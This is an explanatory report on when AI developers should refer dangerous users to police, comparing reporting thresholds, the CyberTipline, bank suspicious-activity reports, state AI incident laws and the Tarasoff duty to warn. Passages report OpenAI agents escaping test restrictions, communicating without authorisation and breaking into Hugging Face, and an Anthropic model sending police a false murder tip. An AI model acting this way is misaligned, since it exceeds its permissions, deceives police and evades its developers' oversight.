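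| Noise | Reviewers dismiss most flags within minutes, and nobody has listed in advance which patterns would be alarming |
| A demanding threshold | Staff record serious concern, and the refusal cites one missing fact, such as a date |
| Divided records | Two teams have notes on the same person, and neither file mentions the other |
| No named decision-maker | Many people have opened the file, but the next step has no name or deadline beside it |
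| A personal cost of speaking | Staff express worries in private messages that never appear in the formal file |
| A partial remedy | The file closes on the day of the ban, with no check for other accounts or remaining danger |

The threshold and partial-remedy explanations best fit what is publicly known about Tumbler Ridge. Noise fits less well, since OpenAI's software and reviewers had already picked out the account. Noise may be a greater problem elsewhere, as it is for banks and child-protection agencies that receive more reports than they can examine. The lack of a decision-maker seems more relevant to unauthorised agent action. One of OpenAI's teams saw its agents communicating without permission weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and nobody escalated what it had seen.

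A developer has some advantages over the FBI. It doesn't need a warrant to read a conversation on its own servers, whereas the Minneapolis agents couldn't open a laptop they knew about without one. It can search all its accounts without asking a rival agency, and its chief executive can put one person in charge of a case the same day. The main obstacle comes later, when the developer has to decide whether to tell anyone.

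In other ways a developer is much weaker. It can't question a user's family, check visa or gun records, demand another company's logs or detain anyone. Even if it combines all its own records, it may have only one of the three pieces of evidence in the earlier calculation, while the police hold the other two.

A developer's incentives also differ from those of a counterterrorism agency. Counterterrorism agencies exist to prevent attacks, so their leaders can expect blame when one succeeds. A developer sells a service to people who expect privacy, and a referral may drive customers away while benefiting strangers. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits have made failing to report more expensive, which may correct this imbalance or push companies into reporting too much.

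The phone programme is also an imperfect guide. Its records did not include the content of calls, and every search began with a number that someone already suspected. Chat logs can contain a plan in the user's own words, and if the user has told nobody else, the police have no suspect to name in a narrower request. Access to chat logs could therefore add more than the phone records did. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board tested claimed successes by asking what would have happened in each case without the access, and that test would work equally well for the cases a developer cites. The Board could do this because the intelligence agencies let it read their classified files.

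## How many false alarms would a lower reporting threshold bring?

When company rules stop staff from passing on a warning they have recognised, the obvious remedy is to require less evidence before telling the police. OpenAI has loosened its criteria since it closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. With a lower threshold, companies should report more of the users who are dangerous, but also more people who only wrote a violent story or lost their temper.

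### When danger is rare

For a system that screens every user, Bayes' rule gives the precision of its flags, the share that concern a real danger:

precision = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of users who are dangerous, s is the detection rate (the share of dangerous users the system flags) and f is the false positive rate (the share of harmless users it flags by mistake).

A hypothetical developer has 1.2 billion users, 1,000 of whom will attack someone within a year unless stopped. Its software flags 90% of these 1,000 and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 harmless users. The result is 900 true flags and about 12,000 false ones, so the precision (the share of flags that are true) is 900 ÷ 12,900, or about 7%.

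Reviewers then read every flagged account. If they refer 80% of the dangerous users and 5% of the harmless ones to the police, the police receive 720 correct referrals and 600 mistaken ones, a precision of 55%. At ten minutes an account, the review takes 2,150 hours, a little more than one full-time employee works in a year. The software has missed 100 of the dangerous users, and the reviewers have dismissed another 180.

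The table shows what happens if the software makes ten times as many mistakes about harmless users.

| | One false flag per 100,000 harmless users | One per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless users flagged | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| Precision of flags | 7% | 0.7% |
| Review time | 2,150 hours | 20,150 hours |
| Dangerous users referred | 720 | 720 |
| Harmless users referred | 600 | 6,000 |
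| Precision of referrals | 55% | 11% |

If the software wrongly flags just 0.01% of harmless users, the company needs about ten reviewers instead of one, and nearly nine in ten of its referrals concern people who posed no danger.

The company could also lower its threshold without changing the software, by telling reviewers to refer doubtful cases. Suppose there are 12,000 false flags, and reviewers now refer 95% of the dangerous users and 20% of the harmless ones. The police receive 855 correct referrals and 2,400 mistaken ones, so precision falls from 55% to 26%. The extra referrals consist of 135 dangerous users and 1,800 harmless ones, or about 13 harmless people for each dangerous one, compared with about 3 across all referrals.

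Nobody can reliably estimate these numbers for a real developer. To estimate the detection rate, a company has to know about the attackers it missed, and it may learn of them only after an attack. The false positive rate is also difficult to estimate, because it's hard to prove that someone was harmless. Mint, relaying the Wall Street Journal, describes a Texas teenager who had ChatGPT act out a shooting at his school. He uploaded photos of himself with a gun and a map of the building. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and employees knew of no violence by him since. If he was harmless all along, a referral would have been a false positive, but OpenAI could have counted it as a success if police had visited him and he had then done nothing.

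### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026. At a precision of 55%, about 110 of 200 referrals would concern dangerous users, and at 11% only 22 would. OpenAI's post of 30 October doesn't show which figure is closer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the post gives no breakdown by outcome or place. Outsiders can't tell how many referrals led to an arrest, a medical assessment or a police conversation with a harmless user, such as a novelist, or how many the police ignored. The post also omits the number of accounts OpenAI banned.

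OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It promises anonymised examples and relevant data. Examples alone won't show what share of referrals were false alarms, since a company can pick a few good referrals from many bad ones. It would help more if OpenAI sorted all its referrals by what the police found, with a category for those where the police never reported back.

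Brian Fishman, who heads strategic risks policy at OpenAI, discussed the referrals at the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in July 2024. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, the 200 or more referrals were about credible and imminent attack planning. If so, OpenAI may be applying its looser criteria fairly strictly. But the website gives the wrong month for the Tumbler Ridge attack, so its description of the referrals may be oversimplified.

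OpenAI reports child sexual abuse far more often. American law requires online platforms that become aware of abusive images to report them to the CyberTipline, a national reporting system. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports between January and June 2026, up 69% from 75,027 in the same months of 2025. It may send several reports about the same user or image, so these totals aren't counts of offenders. OpenAI doesn't publish the outcomes of the reports alongside the totals.

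The volumes differ so much partly because the evidence differs. Sharing an image of child abuse is itself a crime, and software can match a known image against a database. Writing about violence is usually legal, so a reviewer has to predict what the user will do. A company that can report 100,000 abusive images with few mistakes might make many more if it reported violent conversations on the same scale.

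Better software can reduce false alarms without missing more cases. In early internal tests, OpenAI's new classifier for abusive images left reviewers 48% fewer images to check while finding roughly as many abusive ones, Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. In an invented example where the old system flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and find about the same 100. The share of flags that were correct would rise from 10% to about 19%, which fits OpenAI's statement that the new flags were about twice as likely to be right. A similar gain for violent conversations would probably be harder to achieve, because someone planning an attack and someone who isn't can use the same words.

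### Reports that look alike

The CyberTipline, run by the American non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), received 36.2 million reports in 2023. Stanford researchers interviewed 66 people who work with the system, including police officers and employees of online platforms, for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024). They cite NCMEC's finding that only 49% of the reports in 2022 were actionable. The rest lacked information that police needed, or concerned widely shared images that people had already reported many times. Estimates of the share of American reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%.

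These percentages don't measure precision, because a report can correctly identify a crime without leading to an arrest. One officer estimated that 3.8% of the reports his state received in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child being blackmailed with sexual images. Many people would consider that rate worthwhile for such a serious crime.

The volume is still a heavy burden for the police. America's 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children received 908,762 reports in 2023, an average of about 41 a day each. But Grossman and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is choosing among them. An officer may have two reports, each about a person who uploaded a single image, and no way to tell from the reports which to investigate first. One investigation might lead nowhere, while the other might uncover a child whom the uploader is abusing.

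Some of this is the platforms' fault, because they leave parts of the form blank or don't tick the box for memes, which here means illegal images that people share in outrage or as jokes. The law also slows the police down. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a federal appeals court held in 2021 that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the platform has viewed it. At the time of the study, platforms had to preserve reported material for only 90 days, and it was often gone by the time police asked for more.

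An AI developer could avoid some of these problems by having a person review each case and send police the relevant messages with their dates, the user's likely location and the reasons for concern. This would take the developer longer than forwarding an automated flag, but it would save the police much more work.

In 2024 the REPORT Act widened the platforms' reporting duty to include child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which someone contacts a child online to commit a sexual offence or abduction. Reports of trafficking rose by 323% in 2025 and reports of enticement by 158%, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC believes the trafficking figure is getting closer to the true extent of the crime. A jump in reports after a rule change can therefore consist largely of real cases that previously went unreported.

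The quality of the reports also seems to have improved. In 2025 NCMEC classed more than 18.8 million reports as containing enough information for police to act, and more than 4.5 million as lacking information or concerning viral images. These figures add up to more than the 21.3 million reports it received that year, so the exact share that police could act on is unclear, but they suggest it was higher than the 49% of 2022.

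AI companies sent some of the least useful reports. Amazon AI Services submitted more than 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse images in AI training data, and none contained information that could help police find an offender or a victim. More than half of the reports from xAI and from Character Technologies, which offers chatbots that play characters, didn't contain enough information to establish where the offence took place. NCMEC says Amazon and xAI improved markedly in early 2026.

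Police may also have to deal with tips that no person wrote. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a public website. About eleven weeks later, the company told police that an automated testing process was responsible, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026). The model seems to have acted without authorisation, and no dangerous user was involved. The police had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, so it apparently did no harm. But if such tips become common, police may filter public forms more aggressively and discard some genuine warnings. A developer would do better to send its referrals to a named officer who knows the company's staff.

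### Banks and "crying wolf"

American banks must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they suspect that a customer is laundering money or committing certain other crimes. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.8 million SARs, up from 4.3 million three years earlier.

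Nobody knows what share of the reports banks send to FinCEN investigators use. Law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, according to a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, quoted in MeriTalk. FinCEN therefore can't tell banks which kinds of report are worth sending.

FinCEN publishes the share of investigations that involve reports. In fiscal year 2025, 11.7% of the cases opened by criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, began with a SAR or another financial report, but 88.6% had at least one such report about the main suspect. The reports seem to help investigators mostly with people they already suspect, as the telephone records did for the FBI. In five FBI programmes covering crimes such as fraud, corruption and terrorism, about 20,100 SARs named people under investigation.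 That is 0.4% of all SARs filed that year, though other agencies use SARs too, and a report can be useful without naming an FBI suspect.

The libertarian critic Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, estimates that about 275 IRS investigations began with a suspicious activity report (SAR). His title makes the system look worse than it is, because 21.5 million of the 28.7 million reports are routine notices of large cash transactions. Counting only SARs, his estimate works out to one IRS investigation for every 17,500 reports, and it excludes investigations by other agencies. His better argument is that if reports mostly help after police have noticed a crime, police could get the same information with a warrant.

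A much smaller FinCEN programme helps victims of online fraud recover their money. In fiscal year 2025 it handled 392 referrals, and its partners froze half of the $362.6 million that victims had reported stolen. These referrals were easier to act on than a developer's guess about a future attack would be, because the victims already knew about the crime. Still, the programme shows that a few hundred specific reports can achieve a lot when someone acts on them quickly.

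Előd Takáts's *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006) shows how pressure to report can make reports worthless. In his model, a bank examines a transaction and receives a signal that the risk of money laundering is high or low. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report. It fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that it later prosecutes as laundering, but never for reporting an honest customer.

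Let α be the share of transactions that are laundering and δ the probability that the signal is right. After a high signal, the probability of laundering is

αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ))

This is the precision formula again, with δ as the detection rate and 1 − δ as the false positive rate. If the prior probability of laundering, α, is 10% and δ is 90%, the probability of laundering is 50% after a high signal and about 1.2% after a low one.

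The bank's decision depends on the size of the fine. In a simplified example with invented costs, filing a report costs $100, and the government discovers one in ten cases of unreported laundering.

| Fine | Expected fine for ignoring a high signal | Expected fine for ignoring a low signal | What the bank reports | Chance that a reported transaction is laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $2,500 | $61 | High signals only | 50% |
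| $1 million | $50,000 | $1,220 | Everything | 10% |

With the larger fine, the bank reports every transaction, so investigators learn nothing from a report. The chance that a reported transaction is laundering is 10%, the same as for transactions overall. The bank has studied each transaction carefully, but its reports don't show what it learned. Takáts recommends lower fines, and possibly a fee for each report so that banks also pay for unnecessary ones. He notes that in the decade before he wrote, American fines and reports rose while money laundering prosecutions fell.

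Closer supervision doesn't always have this effect. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reporting before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to report more, especially if the authorities then intervened, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. A bank has less to gain by reporting everyone if regulators also check the quality of its reports.

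The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge could put AI developers in the position of Takáts's bank. If courts award large damages for failing to report an attacker, while a harmless user has no similar claim after a mistaken referral, companies will be safest referring almost anyone who writes about violence. A developer has one advantage over the bank in that it can send police the conversation itself, but police can judge how serious it is only if they have time to read it.

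### The people who get reported

False alarms also harm the people reported. Soon after the Tumbler Ridge attack, Canadian law professor Michael Geist warned in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that low reporting standards could expose users to "police investigations or worse". He expects that a duty to report private chats would spread to emails, text messages and files stored online, since other companies hold those in much the same way. According to Mint, OpenAI defended its policy by saying that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family.

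Some groups may also receive more false flags than others. TechCentral.ie cites a warning from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, that biases in training data could lead monitoring software to flag minority groups more often. In the invented example, suppose 10% of users write in a dialect that the software misreads, making its false positive rate three times as high for them as for everyone else. Even if they were no more dangerous than other users, they would receive 3,600 false flags, a quarter of the total, while the other 90% of users would receive 10,800.

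If the threshold were lower, some people might stop telling chatbots about their worst thoughts, including people who want help and would never act on those thoughts. Dangerous users might also become more careful. The company would then detect a smaller share of them, and the change could produce less warning than expected.

Reading more of each user's conversations might reduce the share of reports that are false alarms. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues that current technology can't reliably distinguish a novelist or a scientist from someone planning a crime, and that a credible threat becomes apparent only from behaviour across several sessions. But looking across sessions means searching more of what harmless people write, so reducing mistaken police visits may require more surveillance by the company.

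Geist prefers transparency to a lower threshold. He wants companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of what they disclose to the police. If the standards are too strict, he thinks the government should help develop uniform ones. His proposal would let the public debate the rules before the next attack without exposing anyone's conversations. However, a yearly total has the same weakness as OpenAI's figure of 200. The proposal would be more useful if companies also had to publish what became of their referrals, and if, for example, an independent screening body checked a sample of the cases they dismissed.

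A developer can also set different thresholds for different responses. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company may pause an account if this happens repeatedly. A mistaken pause is an annoyance, so the company can accept many more mistaken pauses than mistaken police visits. But pausing or banning a dangerous user alerts that user without notifying anyone who could stop an attack.

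### The cost of a missed case

The main argument for reporting more people is that a false alarm usually gives someone an unpleasant hour, while a missed warning can lead to deaths. In the invented example, the lower threshold added 135 dangerous users and 1,800 harmless ones to the referrals. If each correct referral has a 22% chance of preventing an attack, as in one of the Tumbler Ridge calculations, the extra referrals would prevent about 30 attacks, with about 60 unnecessary police visits for each one prevented. Many people would accept this if the attacks were school shootings. If the software made ten times as many false flags, there would be about 600 unnecessary visits for each attack prevented, and the choice would be much harder.

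This calculation assumes that police treat each referral as carefully as before, but experience with the CyberTipline suggests that they may not be able to. The 720 correct referrals under the stricter threshold would prevent about 158 attacks. If the extra work reduced the chance that a correct referral prevents an attack from 22% to 15%, the 855 correct referrals under the lower threshold would prevent only about 128. In this example, lowering the threshold prevents more attacks only if that chance stays above about 18.5%.

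At the Southport Inquiry, YouTube's head of UK public policy, Alexander Rawle, said that authorities would be "inundated" if the company reported all the hate speech it removes. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that Nicholas Moss, a barrister for the inquiry, asked Rawle whether he was seriously suggesting that police wouldn't be interested. Rawle is probably right that reporting everything would overwhelm police, but YouTube could report only a small selection of the most worrying users.

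A lower threshold also can't help much when the clearest signs come late. Phoenix Ikner, who pleaded not guilty to killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025, had exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT since March 2024. According to Newsmax's *Florida AG, Canada Suits Target ChatGPT After Mass Shootings* (2026), court records show that he asked his most alarming questions less than two hours before he opened fire. He asked when the student union was busiest and how the country would react to a shooting at the university. A reviewer would have had to read these questions and reach the local police almost at once. An earlier referral would have had to rely on something in the previous 13 months of messages.

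A referral also does not guarantee effective action. Axel Rudakubana had been referred three times to Prevent, Britain's anti-terrorism programme, before he murdered three girls in Southport. The inquiry into the attack found that he "could and should have been" stopped.

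## Who outside the company learns what the records show, and how soon?

American state laws now require AI developers to report certain incidents to the government, but hardly any of the misuse described so far would qualify. When a user threatens to kill people, a developer in the United States mostly decides for itself whether to tell anyone. If it doesn't, outsiders learn of the threat only if the police ask for the records or an employee speaks without permission.

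### The incident laws

In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

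New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in March 2026, gives developers only 72 hours to file ordinary incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that this period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois set the same deadline in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

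In Europe, most leading developers have signed the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists the code's deadlines, which depend on the type of harm.

| Rule | Start | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services (24-hour reports go to police or another suitable authority) | Review it and pass it to the governor, legislature, state agencies or federal government |
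| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Pass it to other government bodies and write more detailed rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | Review it and pass it on, much as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 for signatories, with enforcement due from August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | European AI Office | Ask for more information and for access to test the model |

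The American reports can be very short. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's own use of the model. The law doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services any power to demand the logs. If a large developer fails to report, California's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. IRMI notes that victims can't sue under New York's act.

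European reports must explain the root cause and the chain of events. While an incident is unresolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Officials should learn much more from these reports, though most of the information will arrive too late to protect the first victims.

In the timing test's invented example, the company decided on day 10 to give a warning, the police needed seven days to respond, and the attack came on day 21. If the company took the full 72 hours to report, the police would act on day 20, one day before the attack. If it took California's full 15 days, they would act on day 32. But this comparison makes all three state laws look more useful than they would have been, because none of them would have required a report about that attack.

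### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way, as any of the following:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
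4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

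SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages even if it had been in force in June 2025, because the shooting doesn't fit any of these categories. The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, so it isn't a general duty to warn the police of a dangerous user. Anthropic's best-known hacking case, GTG-1002, probably wouldn't qualify either, since nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion.

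The law also wouldn't cover a much worse plot. Suppose a developer discovers that a user got expert help from its model to make a nerve agent and has bought the ingredients but not yet made it. The risk is catastrophic, but the second category covers only harm that has resulted from such a risk. On a plain reading, the developer doesn't have to report anything until the user has hurt someone.

Arnold and Llerena object to this in general terms. Three of the four categories require actual harm, so most reports would cover disasters that officials already knew about. Arnold and Llerena would prefer a duty to report anything likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as the theft of a model, even if nobody has been hurt.

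Experience with banks and the CyberTipline shows that a broad reporting duty can bury the useful reports, which is a good argument for keeping the definition narrow. Arnold and Llerena would partly address this problem by making reports easy to file, letting companies combine many minor events in periodic reports, and saving rapid reporting for the few that need a quick response. That would work well for officials who want to understand a trend, but it would not help much with a single dangerous user, whose case can't wait for the next periodic report.

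Large developers must already give California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This applies even if no harm has occurred, but the state receives only the company's conclusions, and it may receive them months after someone first noticed a problem in the logs.

### Why the Hugging Face breach may not qualify

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. Nobody was physically hurt and the known financial damage was small, so the first three categories don't apply. Arnold and Llerena therefore examine the fourth, which has three elements.

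The first is deception of the developer. The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But they may simply have used every means available to solve the task, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI has since acknowledged that in late May a team saw its models communicating without authorisation. This may not settle the question, because unauthorised communication isn't necessarily deceptive.

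The second element requires the deception to occur outside a test designed to elicit it. The agents were taking a test at the time, but it was meant to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met.

They find the third condition the hardest to satisfy. The incident has to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a break-in with little damage is far less harmful than mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. Better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in its abilities, and the law presumably doesn't treat every improvement as an incident.

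A regulator could reasonably disagree with them about this, because the element concerns what the incident shows about future risk, and even a small incident can show a lot about that. The agents escaped their developer's control and attacked another company without human direction, and the law lists both kinds of behaviour among the ways a model can cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI has to report only if all three elements are met, so doubts about each element compound. A lawyer who put the chances at 60%, 80% and 30%, and treated them as independent, would conclude that there was about a 14% chance the law required a report. Arnold and Llerena add that a company often can't know whether a model was deceptive, or what its behaviour implies about future risk, until someone has investigated. They think a report should prompt that investigation, so requiring the answers first makes little sense.

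In this case the law would have added little to what OpenAI did voluntarily. On 20 July the company found that its agents were likely involved, so it would have had until 4 August to report under California's law, or until 23 July under a 72-hour rule. It told the public on 21 July. SB 53 also wouldn't have required OpenAI to report how it detected the breach, whether there had been earlier signs, or how quickly it told the victim. Arnold and Llerena want states to have the power to find out.

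A reporting deadline doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed anything to report. The earliest of Anthropic's own test breaches reportedly went undetected for about three months, and even a 24-hour deadline would not have started until someone found it. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on what a risk assessment finds, companies have a reason to do fewer or worse assessments. De Mello Barreto sees the same danger with misuse, since a company that must report only what it discovers may prefer not to look.

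### Permission to warn

American law lets a developer warn the police but does not generally require it to. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts what communications companies may do with users' messages, but it allows a company to give them to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. De Mello Barreto concludes that AI developers already have legal ways to share such information but no clear obligation to use them.

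The exception sets no deadline, and the company chooses what to send and to whom. Most of the referrals OpenAI counts probably reach the police in roughly this way. The police can then visit the user, look for other evidence or apply for a warrant.

The law also allows earlier warnings than OpenAI's old threshold did. It requires danger and urgency, but doesn't require the user to have named a date. A company could argue in good faith that police should pay a visit this week to a user who has a gun and holds a grudge, even if he may not act for months. But if the company is wrong about the danger, it will have exposed a harmless person's private messages, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to wait.

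These restrictions may not cover chatbots. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Stored Communications Act, which contains the emergency exception, applies to ChatGPT. If the Act doesn't apply, developers don't need the exception, but their privacy promises and other privacy laws may still limit what they can disclose.

### When the police have to ask

Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), police in the United States need a warrant or its equivalent to read conversations, and at least a subpoena to get other details, such as a name or email address. Requests must identify the account unambiguously and state the period they cover. Police in other countries may be able to use their own legal process if it is consistent with American law. Otherwise, their government must ask through a treaty or another formal channel, which can be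 slow.

In an emergency, the police can ask OpenAI for data without a warrant, but they have to describe the danger, explain why they don't have time to get a warrant, and show how the data would help prevent the harm. OpenAI then decides whether to disclose anything.

| Emergency requests to OpenAI | Received | Answered with data |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 10 | 1 |
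| January–June 2026 | 28 | Not given |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of requests for content and 65% of requests for other data, but only one of ten emergency requests. It doesn't give reasons, and ten requests are too few to tell whether it was too strict. Some of the police forces may have left out required details, asked about someone with no account, or had time to get a warrant. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* lists no emergency requests for the same period and only two requests for content, both of which the company answered.

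A request can help only someone who already suspects a user. The policy calls for a particular account and period, so an officer can't ask OpenAI for the names of everyone near Tumbler Ridge who is writing about shootings. The local police knew the attacker and had visited her home, but they would have needed a reason to think ChatGPT held evidence about her, and legal grounds to ask for it. Emergency requests are therefore better suited to finding someone who has just made a threat than to discovering a plot that nobody else knows about.

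Most warnings now seem to come from the company. OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026, at least seven times the number of emergency requests it received in the previous six months.

Police who have a suspect but no warrant yet can ask OpenAI to preserve the records, which it will do for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again. This can save a conversation that the company would otherwise delete after 30 days. OpenAI normally tells users about a government demand before handing over their data, but it can withhold notice where the law forbids giving it or in exceptional cases, such as when notice could endanger someone.

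### Tarasoff and a duty to warn

Therapists in California have a stricter obligation than AI developers because of a murder in 1969. In August of that year, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his therapist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff, who was spending the summer in Brazil. The therapist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, then let him go when he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The therapist's superior then told staff to take no further action to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October.

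Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that they could have a valid claim. Under the ruling, if a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. In this case there were about ten weeks in which to give a warning. The therapist told the police during that time, but nobody warned the daughter, who had the strongest reason to act.

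California has since narrowed the duty. In 1980 its supreme court refused to apply it in the case of a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, because the authorities had no identifiable victim to warn. A later statute makes therapists liable only if the patient has told them of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

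The argument for holding chatbot developers to a therapist's duty to warn is that a developer, too, may be the only one who knows of a threat. People confide in chatbots, and the developer can read what they write. A legal duty would also counter the developer's commercial incentive to keep quiet.

But a therapist has training, sees a limited number of patients and can ask them what they mean. A reviewer at an AI company may have ten minutes and a transcript that could be fiction. If a court held a developer liable for every threat it "should have" recognised among hundreds of millions of users, the company might over-report, as the bank does in Takáts's model. A duty limited to threats that someone at the company has read would be fairer, but it would reward companies for having staff read less.

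Fear of disclosure could also stop dangerous people from seeking help, as Justice William Clark warned in his dissent from the 1976 ruling. The economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates in American states as they adopted different versions of the rule, and estimated in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) that laws requiring a warning raised homicides by 5%. One such study can't rule out that other differences between the states caused the increase, and a chatbot isn't a treatment for violent people. But the estimate is a reason to doubt that a stricter duty would necessarily save lives.

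A duty modelled on California's might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Even if she did discuss attacking a shopping mall, the strangers there may not count as reasonably identifiable victims. To cover mass shootings, lawmakers would have to require reports to the police even when the potential victims can't be identified. Many more harmless users would then be reported, because vague violent fantasies would count as well as threats against named people.

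In the United States, such a law probably could not order developers to search for threats. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but not searches a company chooses to make. De Mello Barreto explains that courts have upheld the duty to report images of child abuse partly because companies remain free not to look for them. As one court put it, "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". If the government ordered companies to screen every conversation, a court might treat the screening as a government search.

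He suggests the law on bank records as another model. The Supreme Court upheld a law that makes banks keep certain records and report large transactions, in part because the government still needed legal process to obtain the records themselves. A similar rule for AI could stop developers from deleting flagged conversations too soon. But conversations with a chatbot can be far more intimate than bank records, so he expects that courts might demand stronger safeguards, such as limiting the rule to predefined signs of catastrophic misuse.

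### Canada

Canada's federal privacy act for businesses also permits a warning. A company may disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, as long as it promptly tells the person the information is about in writing. That condition may discourage early referrals, since the notice could alert a plotter whom the police are still investigating.

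In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), an accused man told a psychiatrist hired by his lawyer that he planned to kidnap and kill prostitutes in one district of Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada held that public safety can override even lawyer-client confidentiality if there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, the risk is of serious injury or death, and the danger is imminent. The court said a threat without a date can still be imminent if it creates a sense of urgency. The ruling concerns when a professional may disclose a threat and doesn't oblige an AI company to do so, but its tests would suit a referral policy better than a strict requirement that a threat specify a time and place.

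In 2021, several years before Tumbler Ridge, the federal government consulted on rules that could have required social media platforms to notify the RCMP of harmful content if they had reasonable grounds to suspect an imminent risk of serious harm. Critics objected that this would turn companies into police informants. The government left the idea out of the Online Harms Act it introduced in 2024, and that bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Both proposals excluded private messages, so neither was designed for chatbot conversations.

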